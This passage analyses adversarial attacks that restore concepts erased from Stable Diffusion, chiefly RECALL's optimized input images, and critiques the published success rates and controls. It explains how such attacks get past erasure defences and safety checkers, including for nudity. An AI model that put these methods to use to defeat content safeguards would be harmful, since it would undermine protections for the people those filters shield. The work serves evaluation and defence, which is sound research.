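where ᾱ_t is the picture's share of the mixture. At ᾱ_t = 0.25 the first factor is 1/3, and at ᾱ_t = 0.01 it is 1/99, so the heavier noise makes the divergence 33 times smaller. Under heavy noise an adversarial picture is hard to tell from any other, and ESD's training has probably covered something like it, but the picture also has little influence on the result. With less noise it has more influence and is more likely to fall outside the training distribution.

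ESD's objective doesn't guarantee erasure on unusual latents, but that doesn't prove ESD fails on them. Neural networks often generalize beyond their training data, and ESD-u changes layers that act regardless of the prompt.

The argument is stronger for methods that edit only the matrices W_K and W_V, such as UCE. Let p be a prompt whose keys and values UCE leaves almost unchanged. The rest of the model is unchanged, so for every input image x,

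G_UCE(x, p) ≈ G_original(x, p)

If the original model keeps the parachute in a photograph when the prompt is "a photo", the edited model should too. This suggests that PReMA would also work on UCE models, since it works with harmless prompts on ordinary generators, but the PReMA paper didn't test this. The approximation could become inaccurate if small differences build up over many denoising steps.

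### Adversarial training

The standard way to write adversarial training for concept erasure is as a min-max problem:

min over θ, max over p′ ∈ P(c): R(θ, p′)

Here P(c) is a set of altered prompts close to the concept's text, and R measures how strongly the model shows the concept. The inner maximization finds the most damaging prompt, and the outer minimization changes the weights to resist it.

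AdvUnlearn, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a looser version in which the attacker and defender can have different objectives:

min over θ: ℓ_erase(θ, p\*), where p\* minimizes ℓ_attack(θ, p′) over p′ ∈ P(c)

The attack loss is P4D's. The erasure loss is ESD's, with p\* in place of c, plus the penalty that protects unrelated prompts. If ℓ_attack were exactly −ℓ_erase, this would be the standard min-max problem again.

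In both versions the inner problem searches only over text. Noisy latents do appear in the losses, but the training averages over them and doesn't look for the worst one. Writing R(θ, z, p′) for the result from a particular latent z, we have

max over p′ of E_z[R(θ, z, p′)] ≤ max over z and p′ of R(θ, z, p′)

Training lowers the left-hand side of the inequality, but an attacker with a paired input is interested in the right-hand side. A small value on the left puts no upper limit on the right.

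The average over latents is also rough. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that AdvUnlearn estimates its attack loss from one fresh noisy latent at each step, while RACE reuses a single latent throughout. They optimized text vectors against partly erased models using 100, 10 or 1 latents in total, then measured how well the resulting images matched the concept. For churches, the CLIP scores were 25.23, 24.32 and 23.95. The differences are small, but they suggest that even a text-only search finds weaker attacks when it uses few latents. These latents also come from ordinary generation, so they don't include pictures chosen to attack the model.

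Later work has mostly improved defences against text attacks. In Yin and colleagues' general two-stage formula for adversarial erasure, the attack variable is always a prompt, a token vector or a text vector. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also optimizes the target that replaces the erased concept, but this second variable is text too. With such targets, the success rate of the text attack UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity fell from 64.79 to 5.63 per cent for a version of AdvUnlearn.

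AdvUnlearn probably widens the gap by training the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The text encoder is a sensible place to stop altered prompts because every prompt has to pass through it. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on nudity 64.79 per cent of the time when Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser, and 21.13 per cent when they trained the text encoder. But an input image bypasses the text encoder and goes to a denoiser that can still draw everything it could before.

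Even among text attacks, AdvUnlearn is weaker against those that aren't limited to ordinary words. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered parachutes from it 14 per cent of the time and churches 6 per cent, while CCE, which uses textual inversion, recovered them 48 and 36 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CCE's larger search space. An input image gives an attacker another large space to search.

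### Measurements on erased models

*M-ErasureBench* directly compares the two routes. Its researchers erased ten everyday objects and animals, such as airplanes and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used an object detector to check whether each one came back. They tested ordinary prompts, prompts altered with Ring-A-Bell, and starting latents recovered from pictures of the erased object. They recovered each latent by running the denoising process approximately in reverse, through either the erased model or the original, and then generated an image from it with an empty prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the erased object.

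| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Altered prompt | Latent recovered with erased model | Latent recovered with original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 | 92.9 | 57.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 | 94.4 | 79.0 |

Receler's adversarial training worked very well against altered prompts, which did no better than ordinary ones, but it gave almost no protection against latents recovered with the erased model. We'd expect this if the training had covered only the text.

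The UCE results also fit the argument about preserved prompts. If UCE barely changes the response to an empty prompt, latents recovered with the original model should work about as well as those recovered with the edited one, and they did. ESD's rate dropped to 57.3 per cent, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its behaviour on the empty prompt too.

The effect of prompt wording favours splitting the attack. With latents recovered through the erased model, every method reproduced the object more than 92 per cent of the time under an empty prompt. The rates were above 70 per cent with the prompt "image" and above 50 per cent when the prompt named the object. Naming the object probably triggers the erasure, so an attacker whose picture already carries the concept may do better to leave the word out. *TINA* exploits the same weakness by searching for a starting latent under an empty prompt.

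These rates probably overstate what an ordinary input image can do. A recovered latent contains the detail needed to rebuild one particular picture, whereas image-to-image generation adds random noise that destroys some of the input image's detail. In addition, the source pictures already showed the object, so some successes may be little more than copying.

### Defences that also apply to the picture

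Some erasure methods change more than the model's response to text. Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that steer generation away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. If a denoiser can no longer form a parachute canopy, a harmless prompt doesn't restore that ability. The input image would have to supply the canopy, and the canopy would have to survive the denoising.

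In practice, it is hard to tell whether a defence failed because it doesn't cover the picture or because it is too weak. The weights that ConceptPrune removes are missing for every latent, whatever the prompt, so in that sense it covers the picture. The IVO attack still defeated it, so a defence can cover the picture and still be too weak.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure methods guided by reference images may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. A model trained this way not to generate parachutes might get worse at generating umbrellas or hot-air balloons. The paper proposes TICoE, which uses text and images together to make the erasure more precise.

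An output checker avoids the problem more simply, by examining the finished picture, which depends on both inputs. Moving the concept from the prompt to the input image doesn't hide it from the checker. PReMA tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5's built-in checker and six human judges. Only 12 per cent of all outputs both passed the checker and contained unsafe content when the attack aimed for sexual content, compared with 42 per cent when it aimed for disturbing content.

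The figures rose to 74 and 88 per cent when the researchers added a term to the attack's objective that penalized detection by the checker. They needed access to the checker to optimize that term. MMA-Diffusion's results against unfamiliar checkers suggest that operators can make this harder by keeping the checker private.

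## How is the picture optimized when the attacker can see the model?

An attacker who has an erased model's weights can use gradients to search for a picture that brings the concept back. RECALL does this without changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues released it in July 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a revised version in 2026.

RECALL requires white-box access to the erased model and the ability to run it with an input image as well as a prompt. The attacker also needs one reference image of the erased concept, which can come from anywhere. The experiments used one picture of a parachute for all 50 parachute prompts.

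Liu and colleagues consider this setting realistic because many applications run public versions of Stable Diffusion. They also propose that developers use the attack to test a model before releasing it. Testing seems the more important use for the models they attacked, because anyone who can download an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also download the original, which will draw a parachute without any attack.

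### Matching two noise predictions

The attack first encodes two images with the erased model's own image encoder. The reference image becomes the latent z_ref, which stays fixed. A starting image, mostly random noise with some of the reference mixed in, becomes the latent z_adv, which the attack adjusts.

At each noise level t, the program mixes the same noise ε into both latents, with the weights √ᾱ_t and √(1 − ᾱ_t) used in image-to-image generation.

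The erased model's denoiser then predicts the noise in each of them, with the same prompt c both times. Call the predictions ε̂_ref and ε̂_adv. The loss is the squared distance between them:

L = ‖ε̂_ref − ε̂_adv‖²

The gradient of L with respect to z_adv shows how to change the latent to bring the two predictions closer together. The attack adjusts z_adv at each noise level, from heaviest to lightest. The image decoder then turns z_adv into a picture, which the attacker submits with the original prompt.

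RECALL gets its target from the reference image, so it doesn't need the original model that guides P4D, the text attack Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prompting4Debugging*. The erased model may no longer respond properly to the word "parachute", but a photograph of a parachute still produces some response in the denoiser, and the attack tries to reproduce that response.

The loss doesn't need a classifier either. RECALL needs only one pass through the denoiser for each latent at each noise level, whereas a more direct attack would generate a complete picture, have a classifier score it for parachutes, and compute the gradient back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step. RECALL's method takes less computation, but L measures only whether the denoiser responds to two latents in the same way. The attacker hopes that matching these responses will produce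 a parachute in the finished picture, which L doesn't check.

All the information about the concept in the loss therefore comes from the reference image and the prompt. When Liu and colleagues tried unrelated reference images, such as a picture of a bird, on models with nudity erased, success fell to nearly the level of the prompt alone, though partly related images did better.

### What the prompt contributes

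Because both predictions use the same prompt, some of its effect cancels. Suppose the denoiser simply added a contribution from the picture to a contribution from the text:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) = f(z_t, t) + g(c, t)

Then g would cancel out of the difference, and the attack would find the same picture for every prompt. The prompt can affect the search only by changing how the denoiser responds to the picture, which it does through cross-attention. The optimization therefore fits the picture to a particular prompt without changing the prompt.

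The erasure cancels in the same way. If ESD's push away from parachutes were identical for both latents, it would drop out of L completely. A text attack like P4D has to find words that overcome this push, whereas RECALL can lower its loss without overcoming it. This makes the optimization easier, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a parachute, because the push still acts when the model generates the picture.

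Classifier-free guidance adds another gap between the loss and the final result. As printed, the loss uses only predictions made with the prompt, but guided generation also uses predictions made without it. In the examples that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the guidance strength s is 7, so the guided prediction is

7 · ε_θ(z_t, c) − 6 · ε_θ(z_t)

If two latents give the same prediction with the prompt but different ones without it, guidance multiplies the remaining difference by six.

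### Copying the reference always works

If z_adv equals z_ref, both inputs to the denoiser are identical, and so are its predictions, which makes the loss exactly zero at every noise level and for every prompt. This would be true even of a denoiser with random weights, so a low loss is not evidence that the model retains the concept of a parachute.

The result depends on giving both latents the same noise. The algorithm in the ICLR version does this, but the equations in the main text don't specify whether the noise is shared. With separate noise, a perfect denoiser would correctly return different outputs for two copies of the same picture, and the squared difference would average 2 for each number in the latent.

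Copying isn't necessarily the only solution. Take a latent of just two numbers, and suppose that the first records the shape of a canopy and the second the colour of the sky. Let the denoiser multiply its input by

A = diag(2, 0)

It doubles the first number and returns zero for the second. Write the reference as (r₁, r₂) and the adversarial latent as (a₁, a₂). The shared noise cancels, which leaves

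L = 4ᾱ_t · (r₁ − a₁)²

The sky colour, the second number in each latent, doesn't appear in the loss. With a reference of (3, 1), an adversarial latent of (1, 5) and ᾱ_t = 0.25, the loss is 4 × 0.25 × 2² = 4. Changing the adversarial latent to (3, 5) brings the loss to zero, although its sky value of 5 is still far from the reference's 1. The gradient for the second number is always zero, so that number stays at its starting value.

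Equal noise predictions don't make the resulting pictures equal, either. At any noise level, the model's estimate of the clean latent is

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

If the two predictions are the same, subtracting one estimate from the other gives

ẑ_adv − ẑ_ref = z_adv − z_ref

In the example, the estimates differ by (0, 4), as the inputs did, because the denoiser removes the same noise from both. The adversarial picture therefore keeps its own sky. An optimized picture could thus share the reference's canopy and differ from it in everything that doesn't affect the noise the denoiser removes.

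The attack can also fail in the toy example. Suppose the second number recorded the canopy, and erasure had made the denoiser insensitive to it. The loss L would then reach zero once the sky matched, even with no canopy anywhere, so a zero loss doesn't show that the attack succeeded.

A real denoiser isn't linear, but for small differences it behaves approximately as if it were:

L ≈ ᾱ_t · ‖J · (z_ref − z_adv)‖²

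Here J is the sensitivity matrix, which records how much each number in the noise prediction changes when each number in the input changes. If J shrinks some direction in the latent almost to nothing, z_adv can move far in that direction with little effect on the loss. J changes with the prompt and the noise level, so a direction that has little effect at one noise level may have more at the next. The number of these low-effect directions in a real erased model has to be measured, since it can't be determined from the published success rates.

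The image with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the most effective attack. An unaltered reference image has zero loss by definition, but on the church-erased ESD model it succeeded with 46 per cent of prompts. RECALL succeeded with 96 per cent, so the rest of its procedure must matter a good deal.

### The noisy start

If the search began at the reference, the loss and its gradient would both be zero, and the attacker would submit the reference unchanged. Noise moves the starting point away from that solution. It also gives the picture random features, which can remain after optimization where the loss is insensitive to them.

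The starting image is a weighted average of the reference and random pixels:

starting image = λ · reference + (1 − λ) · noise

This noise is separate from the noise that the program later adds to the latents. When λ is 0.25 and both parts have equal variance, the reference accounts for only a tenth of the mixture's variance, since 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.1. Even so, the mixture contains some of the parachute from the start, so the attack doesn't have to build one from noise alone.

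Attacks succeeded more often as the share of the reference increased, levelling off at around 0.3. The output matched the prompt best at a share of about 0.25, and the match declined after that. In the July 2025 version, Liu and colleagues also compared noisy and clean starts on the church-erased UCE model. The noisy start raised the CLIP score from 23.75 to 27.82, and the Inception Score, which rewards varied and recognizable pictures, from 1.52 to 2.72. Both results suggest that starting too close to the reference limits how much the prompt can shape the picture.

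### Mixing the reference back in

Every few noise levels, the attack moves z_adv directly towards the reference:

z_adv ← (1 − γ) · z_adv + γ · z_ref

The weight γ is small. Unlike a gradient step, mixing changes every number in the latent, including those that don't affect the loss. In the toy example, it would pull the sky from 5 towards 1. Over a full run, the published settings would close about 40 per cent of the original gap for a number that doesn't affect the loss. If the denoiser had become insensitive to canopies, mixing could still bring one back by copying it.

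This step contributed a lot to the results. In the first version's experiments, the success rates with and without it were as follows.

| Erased model | With mixing | Without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, church | 96% | 74% |
| UCE, church | 68% | 34% |
| ESD, Van Gogh | 92% | 52% |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 100% | 68% |

On the UCE model with Van Gogh erased, plain prompts with no picture succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the attack without mixing did worse. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to keep the adversarial latent semantically consistent with the reference. Mixing also partly copies the reference, and they acknowledge that the reference can add its background to the results and make them less varied.

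The two versions of the paper give different formulas for the mixing step. The first version adds γ · z_ref without shrinking z_adv. The ICLR version uses the weighted average above in its text but keeps the sum in its algorithm. If z_adv already equals z_ref, the weighted average leaves it unchanged, but the sum changes it to (1 + γ) · z_ref, and the loss rises again.

### Stopping when a detector finds the concept

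RECALL stops as soon as the erased concept reappears in a generated picture, and the attack counts as a failure if the concept never reappears. A detector checks for the concept, though an attacker could also check by eye. The detector isn't part of the loss and supplies no gradients, which is why Liu and colleagues can say that the optimization needs no external classifier.

Stopping early saves time and avoids spoiling a picture that already works, but it also gives the attack many chances to succeed. The paper records the step at which each attack first succeeded, so the program presumably generates and checks a picture at each of the 50 noise levels. If every check had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, even if the picture never improved. The effect is probably much smaller in practice, because each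 picture resembles the previous one and the checks aren't independent. A fair control would still give an unoptimized picture the same number of tries.

For churches, most successful attacks finished in the early steps, after few gradient updates and few mixings. This suggests that the starting picture or the repeated checks contributed to their success. Detector errors also matter, because if the detector misclassifies a tower as a church at any point, the search ends and the attack counts as a success.

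### From latent to uploaded picture

The attacker decodes z_adv into a picture to submit, and the generator then encodes that picture again. Encoding and decoding both lose some information, so the latent that reaches the denoiser won't be exactly the one the attack optimized. The loss function doesn't account for this, but the attack often works anyway, so the useful changes must usually survive decoding and re-encoding.

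The generator then adds fresh noise. The printed algorithm uses the heaviest noise level, where hardly any of the picture should remain. The experiments probably used less noise, because the reference image without a prompt produced parachutes in 83 per cent of cases on average.

### A plus sign where a minus should be

The aim is to minimize L, so each update should move against the gradient. The general formula in the paper does have a minus sign, but the detailed update has a plus:

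v_i = β · v_(i−1) + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

z_adv ← z_adv + η · sign(v_i)

Here v is a running total of recent gradients, β controls how quickly older ones fade, and η is the step size. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops large gradients from dominating the total. Taking the sign then gives every number in the latent a step of the same size, which helps under heavy noise, where ᾱ_t is close to zero and the raw gradient may be tiny.

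In the toy example, the gradient for the first number at (1, 5) is −4. With a step of 0.1, subtracting the gradient's sign moves that number to 1.1 and lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61. Using the plus sign instead moves the number to 0.9, further from the reference, and raises the loss to 4.41.

The plus sign probably comes from earlier attacks on image classifiers, which try to increase the classifier's loss. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced this kind of update for those attacks, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) writes several related attacks with a plus sign for the same reason. Most likely, RECALL's formula kept the sign when its goal changed, and the program itself minimizes the loss. However, the first version's text also calls the steps "gradient ascent". If the program did increase L, the gradient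 steps would work against the stated objective, and the results would have to come from the starting image, the mixing and the repeated checks.

The algorithm also, oddly, computes the gradient only once at each noise level and reuses it for all the updates at that level. Taken literally, this makes those updates little more than one larger step, because the algorithm doesn't recalculate the direction as the latent moves.

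### Compared with searching over text

RECALL searches over continuous numbers, whereas most text attacks have to end with real tokens. P4D keeps a continuous vector for each token it is optimizing, but runs the model on the nearest vector in the vocabulary. It computes the gradient at that nearest vector and uses the gradient to update the continuous vector. Chin and colleagues tested a version that builds a new prompt from scratch and another that inserts tokens between the original words.

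UnlearnDiffAtk also projects its result onto real tokens, and it adds only three to five of them before the original prompt. Like RECALL, it uses a picture of the concept, such as a parachute, as a guide. Zhang and colleagues use the noise added to that picture as the target, so their loss is low only if the model can denoise the picture well. RECALL compares the model with itself, so its loss can be zero even if the model denoises parachutes badly.

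A text attack can be continuous too. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes CCE as learning a new text vector on the erased model, using six pictures for Van Gogh's style, and then replacing the painter's name in the prompt with that vector. This avoids the projection, but RECALL's picture is easier to submit to a website.

Leaving the prompt unchanged also helps the picture match the request. Across six erasure methods and four concepts, RECALL's successful pictures had an average CLIP score of 30.28, compared with 28.00 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 25.00 for P4D. Liu and colleagues say that RECALL scored highest in every setting, but their figures include exceptions, such as churches on Receler, where RECALL scored 27.73 and UnlearnDiffAtk scored 30.89.

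## How much does the optimized picture add to the prompt?

Liu and colleagues ran RECALL against forty erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one for each combination of ten erasure methods and four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The methods were ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, Receler, ConceptPrune, FMN, SPM and DoCo. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) fine-tunes the model using its cross-attention scores, SPM adds small trained modules, and DoCo is another training-based method. They used 142 prompts for nudity, 50 for each other concept, and one reference image per concept.

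To separate the picture's contribution from the prompt's, they also tested the plain prompt alone, the reference image alone, and the two together without optimization. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the ten erasure methods. It includes UnlearnDiffAtk for comparison because it did best among the attacks that search for a real, typeable prompt.

| Erased concept | Text only | Image only | Text and unaltered reference | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
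|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 24.30 | 9.01 | 27.74 | 63.87 | 80.77 |
| Van Gogh | 59.60 | 0.00 | 37.20 | 97.20 | 97.40 |
| Church | 26.40 | 15.20 | 34.60 | 62.40 | 73.40 |
| Parachute | 19.00 | 83.20 | 69.20 | 59.80 | 97.00 |

RECALL beat the prompt paired with an unaltered picture by 28 points on parachutes, 39 on churches, 53 on nudity and 60 on Van Gogh. The unaltered picture's own contribution varied widely. For parachutes, RECALL gained 78 points over the prompt alone, but 50 of those came from supplying any picture of a parachute. For nudity and churches, the unaltered picture added only 3 and 8 points, so most of the gain came from RECALL's procedure.

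The combined attack outperformed UnlearnDiffAtk, a text attack, by 37 percentage points for parachutes, 17 for nudity and 11 for churches. For Van Gogh the lead was 0.2 points, or one success in 500 attempts, because the text attack already succeeded 97 per cent of the time and left little room to improve. On parachutes, CCE, which optimizes a text vector, succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time, about as often as UnlearnDiffAtk.

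The prompts in these four tests mostly ask for the erased concept openly, so a prompt filter might stop them. Liu and colleagues also used ART, a set of harmless-looking prompts that can still lead a generator to produce unsafe pictures. On the nudity-erased models, these prompts succeeded 2.73 per cent of the time alone and 5.70 per cent with the unaltered reference. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 43.98 per cent and RECALL 65.44 per cent. RECALL comes closest here to an attack split between a harmless prompt and a harmful picture, although the experiment didn't include a filter.

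### When an ordinary picture gets in the way

Adding the unaltered reference picture to the Van Gogh prompts lowered success from 59.6 to 37.2 per cent. Another control by Liu and colleagues helps to explain this drop. Pairing each prompt with a picture of random noise lowered success on all four concepts compared with the prompt alone, to 10.49 per cent for nudity, 26.20 for Van Gogh, 13.60 for churches and 15.40 for parachutes. So starting from a picture can itself lower success, probably because the generator treats the picture as a rough layout to follow.

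The reference did better than the noise picture for all four concepts, by 11 points for Van Gogh, 17 for nudity, 21 for churches and 54 for parachutes. For Van Gogh, this gain was smaller than the prompt's loss from no longer starting from pure noise. The reference alone never produced a detectable Van Gogh on any of the ten models, so it may just have conveyed the style poorly, at least according to this classifier.

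For parachutes, by contrast, adding the prompt made the attack less successful. The reference alone succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time, but adding a prompt that asked for a parachute reduced this to 69.2 per cent. Success fell from 88 to 32 per cent on Receler, and also fell on six other methods. This fits the finding in *M-ErasureBench* that naming the object makes recovery from a latent harder.

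ESD is an exception. The parachute picture succeeded 20 per cent of the time alone and 94 per cent with the prompt. This may be because fine-tuning also made ESD avoid parachutes when it has no prompt. Guidance subtracts a multiple of the no-prompt prediction, so it could then push the picture back towards a parachute. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the push can't be strong enough by itself, because plain prompts succeeded only 4 per cent of the time.

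These results make an unoptimized pair an unreliable tool for an attacker. They also show that one control isn't enough to evaluate a defence, because RECALL beat the unaltered pair on parachutes by 28 points but beat the reference alone by only 14.

### The averages hide large differences between defences

These are the success rates for each erasure method, in per cent. Van Gogh is left out because nearly every entry is above 90.

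| Erasure method | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, RECALL | Church, UnlearnDiffAtk | Church, RECALL | Parachute, UnlearnDiffAtk | Parachute, RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 51.41 | 71.83 | 70 | 96 | 56 | 100 |
| FMN | 92.25 | 100.00 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPM | 88.03 | 96.48 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.45 | 60.56 | 4 | 62 | 14 | 94 |
| MACE | 47.18 | 71.83 | 32 | 50 | 36 | 100 |
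| RECE | 40.85 | 59.86 | 52 | 46 | 34 | 88 |
| DoCo | 87.32 | 92.25 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 98 |
| UCE | 70.42 | 76.76 | 66 | 68 | 42 | 96 |
| Receler | 55.63 | 78.87 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 94 |
| ConceptPrune | 97.18 | 99.30 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

AdvUnlearn shows the largest gap between the two attacks on each of the three concepts. Against it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4 to 14 per cent of the time and RECALL 61 to 94 per cent. One would expect this from a defence that hardens only the text encoder. AdvUnlearn also accounts for more than half of RECALL's average lead on churches. Averaged across the other nine methods, that lead is only 6 points.

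Receler held RECALL's success rate to 20 per cent on churches, by far the best result for any defence in the table. But RECALL succeeded 94 per cent of the time against Receler on parachutes, so the church result doesn't show that Receler resists pictures in general. The church figure also comes from 10 successes out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate between about 11 and 33 per cent.

RECALL doesn't outperform earlier attacks in every case, although Liu and colleagues write that it consistently surpasses them. On churches, UnlearnDiffAtk beat it against RECE (52 to 46 per cent), and CCE beat it against both MACE (60 to 50 per cent) and Receler (26 to 20 per cent). RECALL also lost by one or two prompts in a few other cases.

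Another problem with the averages is that they include models from which the concept was barely erased. ConceptPrune's parachute model still drew parachutes for 88 per cent of the plain prompts. If we keep only the models where plain prompts succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, seven remain for parachutes. On these, the unaltered pair averaged 58 per cent, UnlearnDiffAtk 43 and RECALL 96. In the same order, the averages were 6, 33 and 49 per cent on the five remaining church models, and 14, 45 and 70 per cent on the five remaining nudity models.

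RECALL therefore still has an advantage over both alternatives when the erasure was effective to begin with, though on churches the advantage looks smaller in absolute terms. No Van Gogh model meets this condition, since even the lowest rate for plain prompts, Receler's, was 20 per cent.

### Match with the prompt

Recovering an erased concept, such as a parachute, is less useful to an attacker if the rest of the image doesn't match the prompt. RECALL led overall in CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, but its lead varied with the concept. The averages below cover six of the erasure methods, with the original, unerased model's scores for comparison.

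| Erased concept | Original model | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 31.05 | 28.55 | 30.33 |
| Van Gogh | 33.98 | 28.86 | 32.25 |
| Church | 30.75 | 28.67 | 28.53 |
| Parachute | 31.56 | 25.92 | 30.00 |

RECALL came within about two points of the original model on every concept. It had a clear lead over UnlearnDiffAtk on parachutes and Van Gogh, but not on churches. CCE did far worse, with an overall average of 20.01. In the examples Liu and colleagues print, CCE's learned token replaces the entire prompt, so the model never receives the rest of the request. That probably explains much of the low score.

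The scores cover only successful attacks, so each attack's average is based on a different set of prompts. On the church-erased Receler model, for example, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded with 5 prompts and RECALL with 10. If RECALL also succeeded with harder prompts, and these tend to produce poorer matches, they would lower its average score. A fair comparison would use only the prompts on which both attacks worked.

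### Running time

Liu and colleagues report that RECALL takes about 64 seconds per attack when the erased concept is nudity, compared with 232 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 238 for a version of P4D. On average across nudity, Van Gogh and parachutes, P4D took about 340 seconds, and RECALL was only about twice as fast as UnlearnDiffAtk. These times were measured on a server with fast H100 processors, so the attacks would take longer on an ordinary graphics card.

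They left out prompts that worked without any attack, which is sensible, but they also counted only attacks that succeeded. That makes an attack look faster than it is. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, and successes and failures take T_s and T_f seconds, the average cost of one success is

T_s + T_f · (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.2 and 65 seconds for both successful and failed attempts, each success takes an average of 65 + 65 × 4 = 325 seconds. A failed RECALL attack should take longer than a successful one, because it runs through every step without stopping early. Counting failed attempts matters less for parachutes, where nearly every attempt succeeded. The same correction applies to the text attacks, which fail more often than RECALL on most of these models, so it could widen RECALL's lead.

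### How many tries did each attack get?

RECALL's stopping rule allows up to 50 checks per prompt, whereas the unaltered pair apparently got one try. Some of RECALL's advantage could therefore come from the extra tries rather than the optimization. For comparison, Yin and colleagues generate one image per prompt when they measure attacks.

The size of this effect depends on how luck is spread over the prompts. Take the church-erased AdvUnlearn model, where the unaltered pair succeeded 4 per cent of the time and RECALL 62 per cent. If every prompt had a 4 per cent chance on each independent try, then 24 tries would succeed with probability

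1 − 0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.62

which matches RECALL without any optimization at all. For Receler on churches, where the unaltered pair succeeded 2 per cent of the time, 11 tries would be enough to match RECALL's 20 per cent. But the same 4 per cent could also mean that 2 of the 50 prompts always work and the other 48 never do. In that case retrying would achieve nothing, and the optimization would deserve the credit for the whole increase. The published averages fit both explanations.

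New random noise can bring erased concepts back. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated 20 pictures from each of 200 nudity prompts, changing only the initial noise. They used no input image or adversarial text. Among the prompts that had seemed safe with the benchmark's own noise, nudity appeared in 7 per cent of the new pictures for ESD, 12 per cent for Receler, 22 per cent for MACE, 25 per cent for UCE and 55 per cent for FMN.

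With the benchmark's noise, ESD produced nudity for 28 of the 200 prompts. It did so in 510 of the 4,000 new pictures (20 per prompt). If the other 172 prompts produced nudity 7 per cent of the time, they account for about 240 of these. That leaves about 270 for the first 28, or nearly half of their pictures. Some prompts are therefore much riskier than others, but even those that had seemed safe sometimes produce nudity. If all 172 had the same 7 per cent chance, 77 per cent of them would produce nudity at least once in 20 tries, but the real share must be lower because the risk varies among them.

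The base rates are smaller for objects. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, including churches and parachutes, one at a time. Plain prompts still produced the erased object 1.2 per cent of the time with ESD and 0.1 per cent with Receler. At 0.1 per cent, 50 independent tries would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing the object at least once. Fresh noise and a plain prompt are therefore very unlikely to explain RECALL's 94 per cent success rate against Receler on parachutes. Fresh noise together with the parachute picture might explain it, because that combination succeeded 32 per cent of the time, and eight independent tries at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

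Some of Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that the attack doesn't succeed only through repeated tries. When they made the gradient steps smaller than the best setting, success fell, although the attack had as many chances to stop as before. If repeated tries were the only cause, step size wouldn't matter. The low success with unrelated references is further evidence, because the stopping rule was the same, but an unrelated picture could itself steer the generator away from the concept.

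The test of step count is less informative because more steps give the attack both more optimization and more chances to succeed. Success rose as the number of steps increased from 10 to 50, with little gain after 40. The experiments used fixed random seeds, however. If each check reused the same generation noise, the pictures would differ only through changes in the input image, and the extra chances would help less.

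Two attacks in the table, both from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, vary the noise used in generation, and one of them also uses guidance from a classifier. The unguided attack succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time on churches and 31.0 per cent on parachutes, compared with 26.4 and 19.0 per cent for the plain prompts. But neither attack uses an input image, and Liu and colleagues ran both with the default settings, so they don't match RECALL's budget.

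A random-restart control with an equal budget is missing. It would submit the unaltered pair with fresh noise up to as many times as RECALL checks a picture, using the same detector and stopping at the first success. A second version could start from RECALL's mixture of noise and reference, and a third could keep mixing the reference back in but leave out the gradient steps. On the church-erased ESD model, mixing accounts for 22 of the 50 points that RECALL gained over the unaltered pair. It is not yet known how much of the other 28 comes from the noisy start, the gradients or the extra tries.

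### Can the detectors be trusted?

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false detection. Suppose a classifier wrongly detects a church in 1 per cent of pictures without one. Over 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the unaltered pair, which is checked once. Pictures from one attack resemble each other, so the real figure should be lower than 39 per cent, but an attack that stops at the first detection will still tend to count such errors as successes.

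*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* notes that an attack can reach a high success rate by fooling the detector, so it also requires the picture to match the prompt. RECALL's CLIP scores suggest that most of its parachutes aren't meaningless patterns that happen to trigger the classifier, because their average score is within two points of the original model's. The scores can't rule out a smaller number of errors, since a picture of a skydiver against a clear sky could match most of a parachute prompt with no canopy in view.

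The result for random noise looks suspicious. On the ART prompts, pairing the text with noise produced nudity detections in 7.50 per cent of cases, compared with 5.70 per cent for the reference image. For FMN, the figures were 35.16 and 14.84 per cent. It's hard to see why random pixels would convey a concept better than a picture of it. False detections are one possible explanation.

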